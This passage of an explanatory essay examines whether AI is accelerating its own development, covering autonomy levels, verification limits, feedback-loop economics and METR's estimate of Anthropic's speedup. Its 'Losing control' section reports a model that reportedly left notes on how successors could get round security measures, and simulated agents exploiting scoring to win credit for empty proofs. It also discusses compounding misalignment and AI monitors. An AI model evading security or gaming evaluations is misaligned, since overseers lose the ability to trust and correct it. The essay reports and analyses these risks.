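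Anthropic raises the objection that people still make the decisions that matter most, and that Claude is just a capable assistant if it doesn't make them. It gives two answers. The first is that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas. Breakthroughs like the transformer come years apart, and in between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Agents do this work well, so each person can direct much more research than before, even if Claude never develops good judgement.

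That is a convincing argument that agents matter, but choosing which experiments to run is still just as important. Incremental research also involves choosing, and agents have made it harder by producing more options. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 large experiments, its agents propose 1,000, and 3% of the proposals would work, which is about Karpathy's rate. Picking at random would yield about three improvements. Someone with good enough judgement to pick proposals that work 9% of the time would get about nine, without any experiment running faster. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, already come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

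Anthropic's second answer is that judgement may be another skill that AI lacks at first and later acquires, as happened with explaining jokes. The next-step test gives this some support, since newer models did better at the moments when researchers had gone wrong. But those moments came from the middle of an investigation, after someone had already decided that the problem was worth investigating, so the test didn't measure whether Claude could judge that.

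## AI that builds its successor without people (level four)

AI would also have to make that judgement to meet Anthropic's definition of recursive self-improvement, which is "an AI system capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Nothing at levels one to three meets this definition, however much of the work agents do.

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) draw the line in about the same place. They classify self-improvement by which parts of itself a system can change: its weights, training data, objective, architecture or code. A model that trains on its own solutions, for example, changes its weights and its data. In their scheme, only recursive self-improvement, which they call "currently theoretical", changes all five and produces a series of more capable versions.

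It makes sense to keep the term this narrow because, as long as people do some of the steps, they limit how fast the loop can run and learn something about each new model by building it. Anthropic expects that if AI built its own successors, the pace would depend only on the available computing power and how quickly the systems found ways to use it more efficiently.

AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for overlooking this possibility. Someone who watches only for level four could miss such a speed-up.

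Anthropic's wording doesn't require the successor to be better than the system that built it, but making it better is the hard part. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. The system did so from a single prompt, with no further help. When he asked it to improve the new model, it tried various changes, apparently with some success. The result was still far weaker than the system that built it, mainly because an ordinary user gets so little computing power. AI can therefore already build a model without people, but nobody has shown it building one better than itself.

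### Labour, goals and approval

"Without people" can mean that people do none of the work, so AI writes the code, runs the experiments and repairs the cluster when it breaks. It can also mean that no person chooses the goals, or that nobody has to approve a change before it takes effect.

A lab can remove human labour, human goals or human approval without removing all three. During the main run of AIDE², the system that rewrote its own research agent, nobody wrote the rewrites or approved the seven that the system kept, but people had chosen the tasks and the grading. A company whose agents did all the work would still have human goals and approval if its board decided what the next model should be good at and voted on whether to release it.

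Conitzer reports that attendees discussing RSI at an AI safety event in October 2026 soon asked whether a process counts as RSI if people still do some steps, which seemed to them to be happening already, or if people only supply hardware or approve proposals. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed the Gödel machine, thinks hardware matters too. According to Schlak's (2026) Der Spiegel article, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?*, he expects the real leap once robots can operate the machines and tools that only people can operate now, and so build more robots.

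Anthropic's definition clearly rules out human labour. It also seems to rule out human choice of goals, since Anthropic describes Claude's weakness at choosing goals as the gap between today's AI and a system that could design its own successor. It is less clear whether the definition rules out human approval, because when Anthropic imagines AI building its successors, people move most of their effort into oversight and verification and might still be able to withhold approval.

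Approval is also the hardest of the three to assess from outside, because someone can approve every proposal without really making a decision. Conitzer compares this to a judge deciding whether to grant bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges tend to defer to a fairly simple program on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI that argues for an even more capable one. A useful check would be how often the people in charge refuse, and whether they could explain why.

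### How one team rated its own agents

*ZGCM-1* (September 2026) gives unusually detailed evidence of which tasks are closest to level four. It describes how a team at two institutes in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, trained a language model with about 7 billion weights from scratch, with a lot of help from agents. Nine core contributors each rated how much autonomy the agents had in 11 kinds of task.

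Their scale runs from L1 to L5, and L5, not L4, corresponds to level four on the ladder. At L1, AI helps with single steps. At L2, it carries out procedures that people specify. At L3, it adapts its own approach but needs approval for important decisions. At L4, it plans, acts and tries again by itself towards a goal that people set. At L5, it also finds the research goals and coordinates the work across all stages. The table shows the number of ratings for each task and the level the team then agreed on.

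| Task | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Agreed level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and monitoring experiments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 1 | L4 |
| Deployment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 0 | L4 |
| Evaluating models | 1 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 0 | L3 |
| Managing computing resources | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Writing low-level chip routines | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Acquiring data | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | L3 |
| Generating synthetic data | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1 | 0 | L3 |
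| Cleaning data | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing training software | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | L3 |
| Designing learning algorithms | 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | L2 |
| Designing the architecture | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | L2 |

Operational tasks received the highest ratings. In one case, agents studied how data moved through the team's storage system and adjusted the training software to suit, which made training substantially faster. Architecture and algorithm design received the lowest ratings, and nobody rated either above L3. At L2, an agent can fill in a standard design and test variants that a person has chosen.

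These are opinions about one project from the people who worked on it, and they disagreed considerably. One contributor rated model evaluation L1, while seven rated it L4. The low ratings for design may also partly reflect how little new design the project needed. The team took its optimizer from earlier work and used the same ratio of local to global attention layers as Google's Gemma 3, so it had less reason to use agents on the architecture. A lab looking for a successor to the transformer might use its agents differently.

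Still, the pattern agrees with what Anthropic and OpenAI report about their own agents, and only one of the 99 ratings was L5. The team was also more cautious about evaluation as a group, settling on L3 even though seven of its nine members had individually rated it L4.

### Judging improvement

The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, told Schlak that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". If an AI can't evaluate what it has made, its self-improvement loop may stop after the first round.

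Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, explain the problem with a short piece of mathematics. Suppose a successor learns only by imitating the current model's output. Call the current model's probabilities Q and the successor's R. Then:

successor's expected loss = H(Q) + D(Q‖R)

H(Q) measures how unpredictable the current model's output is, and training the successor doesn't change it. D(Q‖R) measures how far the successor's probabilities are from the current model's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. Perfect training brings it to zero, which makes the successor a copy. If the current model gets a question right 70% of the time, the copy does too. Imperfect training produces something different, but nothing makes the difference an improvement, and over many rounds it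 can lead to model collapse.

A self-improvement loop needs some way besides imitation to identify which changes are better. Tests do this for programming, and proof checkers do it for mathematics. A proof checker rejects an invalid step even if the model assigned it a high probability. Because the check doesn't depend on the model, the model can write all the candidate programs and proofs itself and still improve.

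Zenil and colleagues first made their argument in January 2026 and have since narrowed it. They argue that the absence of people matters less than the absence of an independent signal of correctness. An AI that reads instruments, runs experiments and submits its ideas to a proof checker might detect its own errors with hardly any human help. A lab full of people would be worse at catching errors if they accepted the model's assessments of itself without checking them.

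Their revised version also rejects the stronger claim that a loop must always get some minimum share of its data from outside. Suppose the outside share is a half in the first round, a third in the second, a quarter in the third and so on, and each round removes that share of the model's remaining error. After 99 rounds, the outside share is down to 1%, but only 1% of the original error is left. If the shares are instead a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, about half the error remains after 99 rounds, and it never falls below half. Both shares shrink towards zero, but only the first series adds up to enough correction to bring the error towards zero as well. The share of outside data a lab uses this year therefore doesn't show whether its loop will eventually correct its errors.

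People who expect AI to improve itself often point to self-play and formal proof. AlphaZero became superhuman by playing against itself, and a theorem-proving system can write both its own conjectures and its own proofs. Zenil and colleagues accept these examples but say they fit the argument, because the rules of chess stay the same whatever the program learns, and the proof checker doesn't learn from the prover. That seems right. The examples show that a loop can improve without people or human data, but not that it can do so when its own judgements are the only test.

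Research taste, the ability to pick out promising problems and ideas, is much harder to check in this way. A proof checker can verify that a proof is valid but not that the theorem was worth proving. A research direction can be tested externally, by whether it leads to a better model, but that test is very slow. An automated search can score thousands of small programs in a day, but if testing an architecture at full size takes three months, a lab that tests one at a time gets four results a year, each affected by everything else that changed in the meantime. An AI could learn taste from smaller experiments, as people do, but it would then have to judge which results will hold at a larger scale.

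Once every new version of a model scores near the maximum on a test, the test no longer shows which version is better, and someone has to write a harder one. On SWE-bench, the set of real software problems, models went from scores in the low single digits to near the maximum in two years, according to Anthropic. On CORE-Bench, where models must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, scores went from about 20% to near the maximum in 15 months. Chess doesn't have this problem, because a stronger opponent is always available and the rules still decide who won.

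At level four, AI would have to write the new tests. An AI that changes its own evaluator could make it stricter and more accurate or make it more lenient, and the AI's score would rise in either case. Telling these apart would require a separate check that the AI hasn't written.

The ZGCM-1 team ran into a small version of this problem when it built a benchmark to use during development. The benchmark has 2,503 short tests of 183 separate abilities, and a full run takes two or three minutes. Models drafted many of the questions, reference answers and scoring programs. The team found that it couldn't rely on the models alone to refine the benchmark, because they could repeat their earlier assumptions or miss errors they shared. Human experts had to settle disagreements, look for systematic failures and approve any substantial change. This is the team's account of its own work, not a controlled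 experiment, so it can't show that models will always need such help.

None of this proves that level four is impossible. Zenil and colleagues say that a system could keep improving if it proposed explicit theories or designs, worked out what they predict and tested those predictions against the world. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, is more optimistic. He told Schlak that solutions to all the obstacles already exist and only need refining. He compared self-improving AI with image generators before 2016, which made poor pictures then but realistic ones within a few years. Clune has an interest in the answer, since he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI. His comparison also leaves out the difficulty of judging whether an AI has improved, since anyone can see whether a picture is realistic.

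### Losing control

Besides speed and high test scores, people want a successor to be honest and to behave well when nobody is watching, and no proof checker can confirm either. A flaw that the evaluator can't detect will pass into the next model, much as bad solutions pass a weak checker at level one.

In the last of three possible futures that Anthropic describes, AI systems build their successors. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, meaning they act against what their developers intend. Anthropic warns that the main danger in this future is that these rare failures could compound from one model to the next, becoming more frequent and less understood until people lose control.

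Suppose a model behaves badly in one task out of 10,000, and each successor behaves badly 1.5 times as often as the model that built it. The tenth successor would behave badly in about one task out of 170. If the rate instead halves with each successor, the tenth would behave badly in about one task out of 10 million. Anthropic doesn't know whether the rate would rise or fall. It thinks the models might discover better ways of aligning their successors, or be wise enough to stop if they couldn't. It also admits that people might be unable to build the tools to find out which was happening.

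A flaw can also pass from one model to its successors outside training. Schlak cites a Reuters report, based on several unnamed sources, that OpenAI staff found notes that one of the company's AI models had left in its internal systems. The notes reportedly described how future versions could get round internal security measures. If the report is accurate, a model can try to influence its successors without helping to build them.

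People may also be too slow to check the work. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred agents into a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for proofs that proved nothing, and others copied it. Some agents noticed and complained, and one sent the organisers a technical report with a fix. These warnings were accurate and arrived early enough to matter, but no person was there to act on them. The contest had collapsed about half an hour after the trick was discovered, and people read the complaints only afterwards. The experiment also shows that mathematics offers a reliable signal only if the scoring actually checks the proofs.

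Labs already use AI to check the work of other AI. Dawn Song, a vice-president for AI research at Meta, said that AI is now needed to monitor the work of AI agents because people alone can't keep up (정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*). This makes checking faster, but a person then has to trust the monitor.

Some safety researchers hope to automate alignment research, so that AI works out how to keep its successors safe. Conitzer doubts that people can hand over all of this work. If they do, he points out, building the system that takes over is the last alignment work they will ever do, and they get no second attempt if that system is misaligned. He expects them to do this badly, because several recent safety failures came as a surprise even with people closely involved. He calls relying on automated alignment a "Hail Mary", though he considers it better than nothing if RSI is going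 ahead anyway.

Conitzer also thinks that nobody yet has a clear idea of what to prepare for. At the October event, organised by the nonprofit FAR.AI, his group had to list conditions under which going ahead with RSI would make sense, and these ranged from fixing security holes in software to making sure that AI didn't take over most of the universe with space probes. He came to believe that the participants were picturing different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI that stayed mostly inside computers. Others imagined AI running factories and robots, but for reasons people could follow. A third possibility was that AI might come to think in ways people can't follow at all, so that asking for their opinion would be like asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. Better computer security would help people prepare for the mildest of these outcomes but would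 do almost nothing about the last.

Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) quotes Anthony Aguirre as saying that AI that builds its successor without people is "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" and that the companies are doing it anyway. He points to Anthropic's charts, which show AI doing more and more of the research. The charts can't show how dangerous the final step would be, because no system has taken it. But the possibility of a disaster that people might not be able to undo is enough reason to agree with Aguirre that the step is a bad bet, even if disaster isn't likely.

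### Co-improvement

Weston and Foerster propose building AI that is good at doing research with people, so that each makes the other better, rather than trying to remove people from AI research. They call this co-improvement. Both have also worked on the alternative. Weston helped write *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, and Foerster helped create The AI Scientist, a system meant to automate research from start to finish.

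They think co-improvement would be faster, at least for now. Big advances in AI have usually combined a new method with new data, as when the neural network AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures. Each advance took researchers a lot of work and many dead ends. People and AI are currently good at different things, so a team of both should find the next advance sooner than either would alone.

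Weston and Foerster also think that keeping people involved would be safer. People involved at every step can see where the research is going and change its direction. A fully autonomous system might pursue the wrong goal from the start, because whoever told it to "solve AI" left out something that people need. AI could also help researchers fix its own faults. For example, Weston and Foerster hope that AI with superhuman skill in machine learning theory could help make systems that are provably safe.

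Researchers at AI labs already work with agents all day, but Weston and Foerster argue that today's models are good research partners only as a by-product of being good at other things. Coding ability improved quickly once developers built tests for it and trained models to pass them, and Weston and Foerster want the same effort put into collaboration. Their list of shared tasks covers the whole development loop, including choosing problems, writing benchmarks, designing experiments, analysing errors and working out the values a model should follow. An AI trained in this way might, for instance, explain why it prefers one experiment to another, so that a researcher can argue with it.

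This plan suits the evaluator problem fairly well because it keeps people involved where models are weakest. But the argument from speed holds only for a limited time, since Weston and Foerster themselves expect AI to outpace people in more and more respects. Once an AI working alone does better research than one that has to stop and explain itself, keeping people involved slows a lab down, and its competitors can gain by leaving them out. Human code review already slows work at Anthropic. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic both intend to hand as much research as possible to AI, eventually leaving people only to read results and reports.

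Conitzer uses game theory to find when competition has this effect. Two players each decide whether to start RSI. Starting it gives a player a benefit of 1 and causes expected damage r to each player. In one version of the game, the damage doubles if both start. In the other, it stays at r even if both start, as it would if either every RSI process would end humanity or none would.

| Damage (r) | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
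|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start, and each gains 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 3/4 |
| 3/4 | Both start, and each loses 1/2 | Both start, and each gains 1/4 |
| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either both start and each loses 1/2, or neither starts |

Only one of these six cases is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by starting, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither had started. It occurs when the damage adds up and r is between 1/2 and 1. When r is above 1, starting harms a player more than it helps, so a selfish player who understood the risk would not start even if the other did.

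The bottom right case is closest to the argument that a lab may as well go ahead because somebody else will. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the house may burn down anyway, so the other loses nothing by lighting candles too. But neither would light any if they trusted the other not to. He suggests they might light them simply out of a habit they formed when the candles were small.

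The same reasoning applies to a lab deciding whether to keep people in its loop. If the lab thinks removing them is only slightly dangerous, competition will probably lead it to remove them, as the objection predicts. If it thinks the danger is large and shared, it has good reason to keep them, provided it can trust its rivals to do the same. Conitzer's game assumes the players agree about r, but AI companies clearly disagree about the risk. One company that puts r at 1/4 could spoil an agreement among the rest.

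Developers would also find it hard to trust one another. Anthropic says it expects to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably do the same, but notes that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that a developer that continued in secret could take the lead. An agreement to keep people involved might be even harder to check than a pause. An inspector could perhaps find out whether a company's chips were running, but would have trouble telling whether a researcher had chosen an experiment or only clicked "approve".

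## Does less human work mean faster progress?

People who worry that competition will push humans out of the development loop assume that a lab moves faster without humans. But removing them can speed up a single task without speeding up the whole lab. If AI does most of the work but humans still do the slowest steps, the lab's pace will hardly change. A lab can also speed up while humans stay involved in everything, for instance by buying more chips.

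Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that full automation doesn't guarantee acceleration, though people often assume it does. Good did so when he went straight from a machine that designs better machines to an explosion. They avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask instead about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that AI can keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. Whether that is happening is the main factual question that divides people who expect an explosion from people who don't.

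### Amdahl's law

Suppose a research project takes 50 working days. Writing code and running experiments take 40 of them, and people spend the other 10 deciding what to try and checking the results. If agents do the 40 days of work ten times faster, it takes 4 days and the project takes 14, which is about 3.6 times faster overall. If the agents needed no time at all, the project would still take 10 days, so it could never go more than 5 times faster. Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl:

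overall speedup = 1 ÷ (share left alone + share sped up ÷ its speedup)

| Share of the work that becomes ten times faster | Overall speedup | Limit if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

The right-hand column is a good reason to expect that taking humans out of the work will eventually matter a lot. Automating the first 80% of the work raises the limit from 1 to 5, while automating most of the rest raises it from 5 to 100.

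But the law assumes that the human part of the work takes as long as before. If agents produce so many results that people need 20 days instead of 10 to check them, the project takes 24 days and is only about twice as fast as before.

Handing the last 10 days of human work to an AI can also slow progress. Suppose that when people do the choosing and checking, each project takes 14 days and three in ten lead to something useful. The lab then gets a useful result about every 47 days. If an AI does the choosing and checking in one day, each project takes only 5 days. But if the AI has worse judgement and only one project in ten is useful, the lab gets a useful result every 50 days, even though it finishes projects nearly three times as fast.

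Estimates based on Amdahl's law can also be too pessimistic, because labs don't work through a fixed list of tasks. They do more of a given kind of work when it takes less effort. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors at Anthropic a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so the company benefited from having fewer errors rather than from saving four years of work.

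### Loop gain

Amdahl's law covers one speedup. An explosion needs each speedup to help produce the next, and loop gain measures how strongly it does so. With a loop gain of 0.6, the first improvement leads to one 0.6 times as large, then 0.36, then 0.216 and so on. The total approaches 2.5 times the first improvement, and rounds after the tenth add almost nothing. With a gain of 1, every round adds as much as the first, so ten rounds add up to 10 times the first improvement. With a gain of 1.2, each round adds more than the last, and ten rounds add up to about 26 times the first improvement.

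A loop with a gain below one is too weak to cause an explosion, but it can still make a lab more than twice as fast. People and new chips keep supplying improvements, and the loop adds to them. If people and chips supply one improvement per round and the gain is 0.6, the lab's pace levels off at 2.5 improvements per round. In general, the pace settles at 1 ÷ (1 − gain) times what it would be without the loop.

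Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, breaks this down into things that a lab could in principle measure. "Gain" here has a narrower meaning, namely how much an improvement in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. Closure is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model. Hardness is how much more difficult further progress becomes as AI improves. Together they give a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for how many people each patient infects:

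reproduction number = gain × closure ÷ hardness

Suppose one unit of improvement could raise research productivity by 40%, but only half of that gain is realized, and further progress becomes 25% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 0.8, and the effect of each improvement fades. If the lab fixes its testing so that three-quarters of the gain is realized, the number rises to 1.2 and improvements start to amplify each other, even though the models are no more capable.

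Closure and autonomy are different, though easy to confuse. Burtsev points out that a lab with many people can have high closure if they evaluate and adopt AI's work efficiently, and that a highly autonomous system has low closure if its work keeps failing evaluation. Removing people can therefore raise or lower the reproduction number.

The remaining part of the model is delay, the time it takes for an improvement to lead to better research. Delay affects how quickly improvements amplify, but not whether they do. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, the extra progress from an improvement can't double faster than about every 1.9 years, however much the lab spends. Cutting the delay to three months would halve that minimum doubling time.

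In this model, more staff and chips make everything happen sooner, including running out of easy ideas, so they speed up progress without changing the reproduction number. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop with a reproduction number only slightly above one can also look like ordinary progress for a long time.

Burtsev ran the model with four different gains to show how much the strength of the loop could matter. He set it up so that without feedback, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive after 24 years and superintelligence after 96.

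| Highest reproduction number reached | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 96 |
| 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 11 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

Nobody has measured the gains, so Burtsev chose values that would produce contrasting results, and the dates aren't forecasts. In the second row, superintelligence arrives 22 years sooner even though the loop is nowhere near amplifying itself. In every row the number eventually falls as the remaining ideas get harder to find, so even a strong loop stalls unless someone finds a new approach.

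Labs also learn from each other. Suppose each of two labs has a reproduction number of 0.7 by itself, and each lab's improvements add 0.4 at the other. Neither lab's own loop amplifies, but the number for the pair is 1.1, so an inspector who studied one lab at a time would miss the amplification.

### Can research labour replace chips?

Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar threshold in a different way. They measure the strength of each link in the loop by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. Today's algorithms affect tomorrow's in two ways. First, better algorithms affect how easy it is to find further improvements, and in most industries this elasticity is well below one because ideas get harder to find. Second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find improvements. The elasticity of this second effect is the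 product of the elasticities of its two links. Acceleration sustains itself if the elasticities of the two effects add up to more than one.

For example, suppose the direct path contributes 0.5. If algorithms that are 1% better make AI 0.5% more capable, and AI that is 1% more capable finds improvements 0.6% faster, the longer path adds 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The total is 0.8, so the acceleration dies out. If AI became twice as useful in research, the total would be 1.1 and the acceleration would sustain itself.

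Cunningham and colleagues also made a rough estimate for real AI, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, the figure has been about 9% since coding agents came out. In Burtsev's terms, this corresponds to a reproduction number of roughly 0.6 (9 ÷ 15). The estimate has all the problems of relying on what engineers report. Cunningham and colleagues also say the figure has been rising lately, so they don't rule out crossing the threshold soon.

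How much automating research speeds up AI progress depends largely on whether research labour can replace computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and AI can multiply the labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. The extra labour can make up for a shortage of chips if better thinking lets a lab run fewer experiments. But if every idea needs a large test, the extra researchers will have to wait for chips.

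Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is high when one input can easily replace the other. The table shows how research output changes in a simple model where labour and compute start out equally important and only labour increases.

| Increase in research labour | Hard to replace compute (0.5) | In between (1) | Easy to replace compute (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
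| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times | 30 times |

When compute is hard to replace, the result is the same as under Amdahl's law with half the work not sped up, so output can at most double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to test whether labour can replace compute. They found that it can in their baseline model, but not in a second model that accounts for how large frontier experiments have become. The data come from only four companies and mostly from before agents could do research, so more of the same data probably wouldn't help much to settle the question.

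Experiments are only one possible bottleneck. Labs could also run short of training data, chips for training, chips for running agents, or people with good research taste. In a July 2026 note published by METR, Whitfill and Cunningham say they don't find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming. They can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

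### Code, surveys and a randomised trial

Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, but that share doesn't measure how fast the company is progressing. The amount of code per engineer is a slightly better measure. It was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and by the second quarter of 2026 was eight times its 2024 level. Anthropic says this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since it measures quantity and not quality.

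Code that works may also not be worth keeping. METR's *Notes*, a list of its informal research, includes a March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agent-written fixes that passed the tests on SWE-bench Verified. In the same list, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code implies that Anthropic's researchers are more than twice as productive. That is plausible, but the gain depends on how much code matters to research. If research output grows with the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code doubles output, but if it grows with the sixth root, output rises by only about 40%.

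In March 2026, Anthropic also polled 130 people from its research teams, and the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that one reading of the figure is very unlikely, namely that AI helps as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. People might well finish their coding four times faster without the rest of their work speeding up, in which case Amdahl's law implies a smaller overall gain.

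METR (2026) had similar complaints about another staff survey, in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size, how it framed the questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

People can even be wrong about whether AI helps at all. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on tasks from open-source projects, with each task randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the developers believed it had made them faster. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) treats the result as a snapshot of the tools of that time. Those tools were far weaker than today's, so the trial is now mainly a reason to distrust self-reports.

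New data from METR (2026), published in February, suggested that AI had begun to speed developers up. The size of the effect was hard to estimate because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back tasks they might have had to do without it. The experiment therefore probably missed some of the work where AI helped most. In a more recent METR pilot, people had eight hours of their own time to speed up a program for fine-tuning a model, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Comparing two models meant that nobody had to work without AI.

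### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published the most thorough outside study so far of whether AI is speeding up a lab. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 of the lab's employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

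METR measured the models' progress directly, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says this drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on an overall estimate of roughly two but wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

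Unreleased models also affect the estimate. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). From public models alone, someone could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and the trend otherwise stayed the same. In *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum user replotted METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate fits the data quite well. The jump might come mostly from training a bigger model, which a lab can do without help from AI.

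Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. The 80% is a share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2. AI would then be making Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI, not twice as fast.

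The timing also makes it harder to link faster progress to AI's share of the work. The faster growth began in October 2025, but Claude still led less than 1% of Anthropic's model research and development in February 2026. METR thinks factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Claude was already writing a lot of code by then, so it may have helped a good deal even though it led almost none of the work.

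Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. The company told METR that it didn't want to reveal secrets that would speed up its rivals. That is a legitimate reason, but it leaves readers with one index and METR's account of the rest. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this judgement too.

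METR has some independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that it is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it studies, although they give it access and free use of their models. Its findings also went beyond what Anthropic had told the public. The company's August 2026 risk report said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version expressed less certainty, putting the central estimate just below a twofold speedup and calling it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

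The difference matters because Anthropic treats AI doubling its pace of progress as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had also become less confident in its answer about whether they had. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains.

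### How much labour a doubling takes

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, has calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose algorithms used to supply 0.6 of each unit of progress and compute 0.4. If total progress doubles to 2 and compute still supplies 0.4, algorithms must supply 1.6, or 2.7 times as much as before. Cotra's own range is two to three times.

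Finding better algorithms takes both labour and chips for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, as in the middle column of the substitution table, where output grows with the square root of labour. Researchers then need four to nine times the labour to get two to three times the output. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so by now they might need about ten times as much labour. Anthropic staff informally report about twelve.

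The agreement between ten and twelve means less than it seems to. Staff estimates are the kind of evidence that misled METR's developers in 2025, and Cotra's calculation depends on how easily labour can replace compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't settle. If compute were as hard to replace as in the table's 0.5 column, no amount of labour could more than double the output. METR's estimate is therefore some evidence against that case, unless Anthropic also gained a lot of compute for experiments.

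If Cotra is about right, AI has multiplied research labour tenfold but only doubled the pace of progress. A large gain in labour can therefore produce a much smaller gain in how fast models improve. People who expect an explosion tend to stress the tenfold figure as evidence of how much help researchers already get.

### Are discoveries speeding up?

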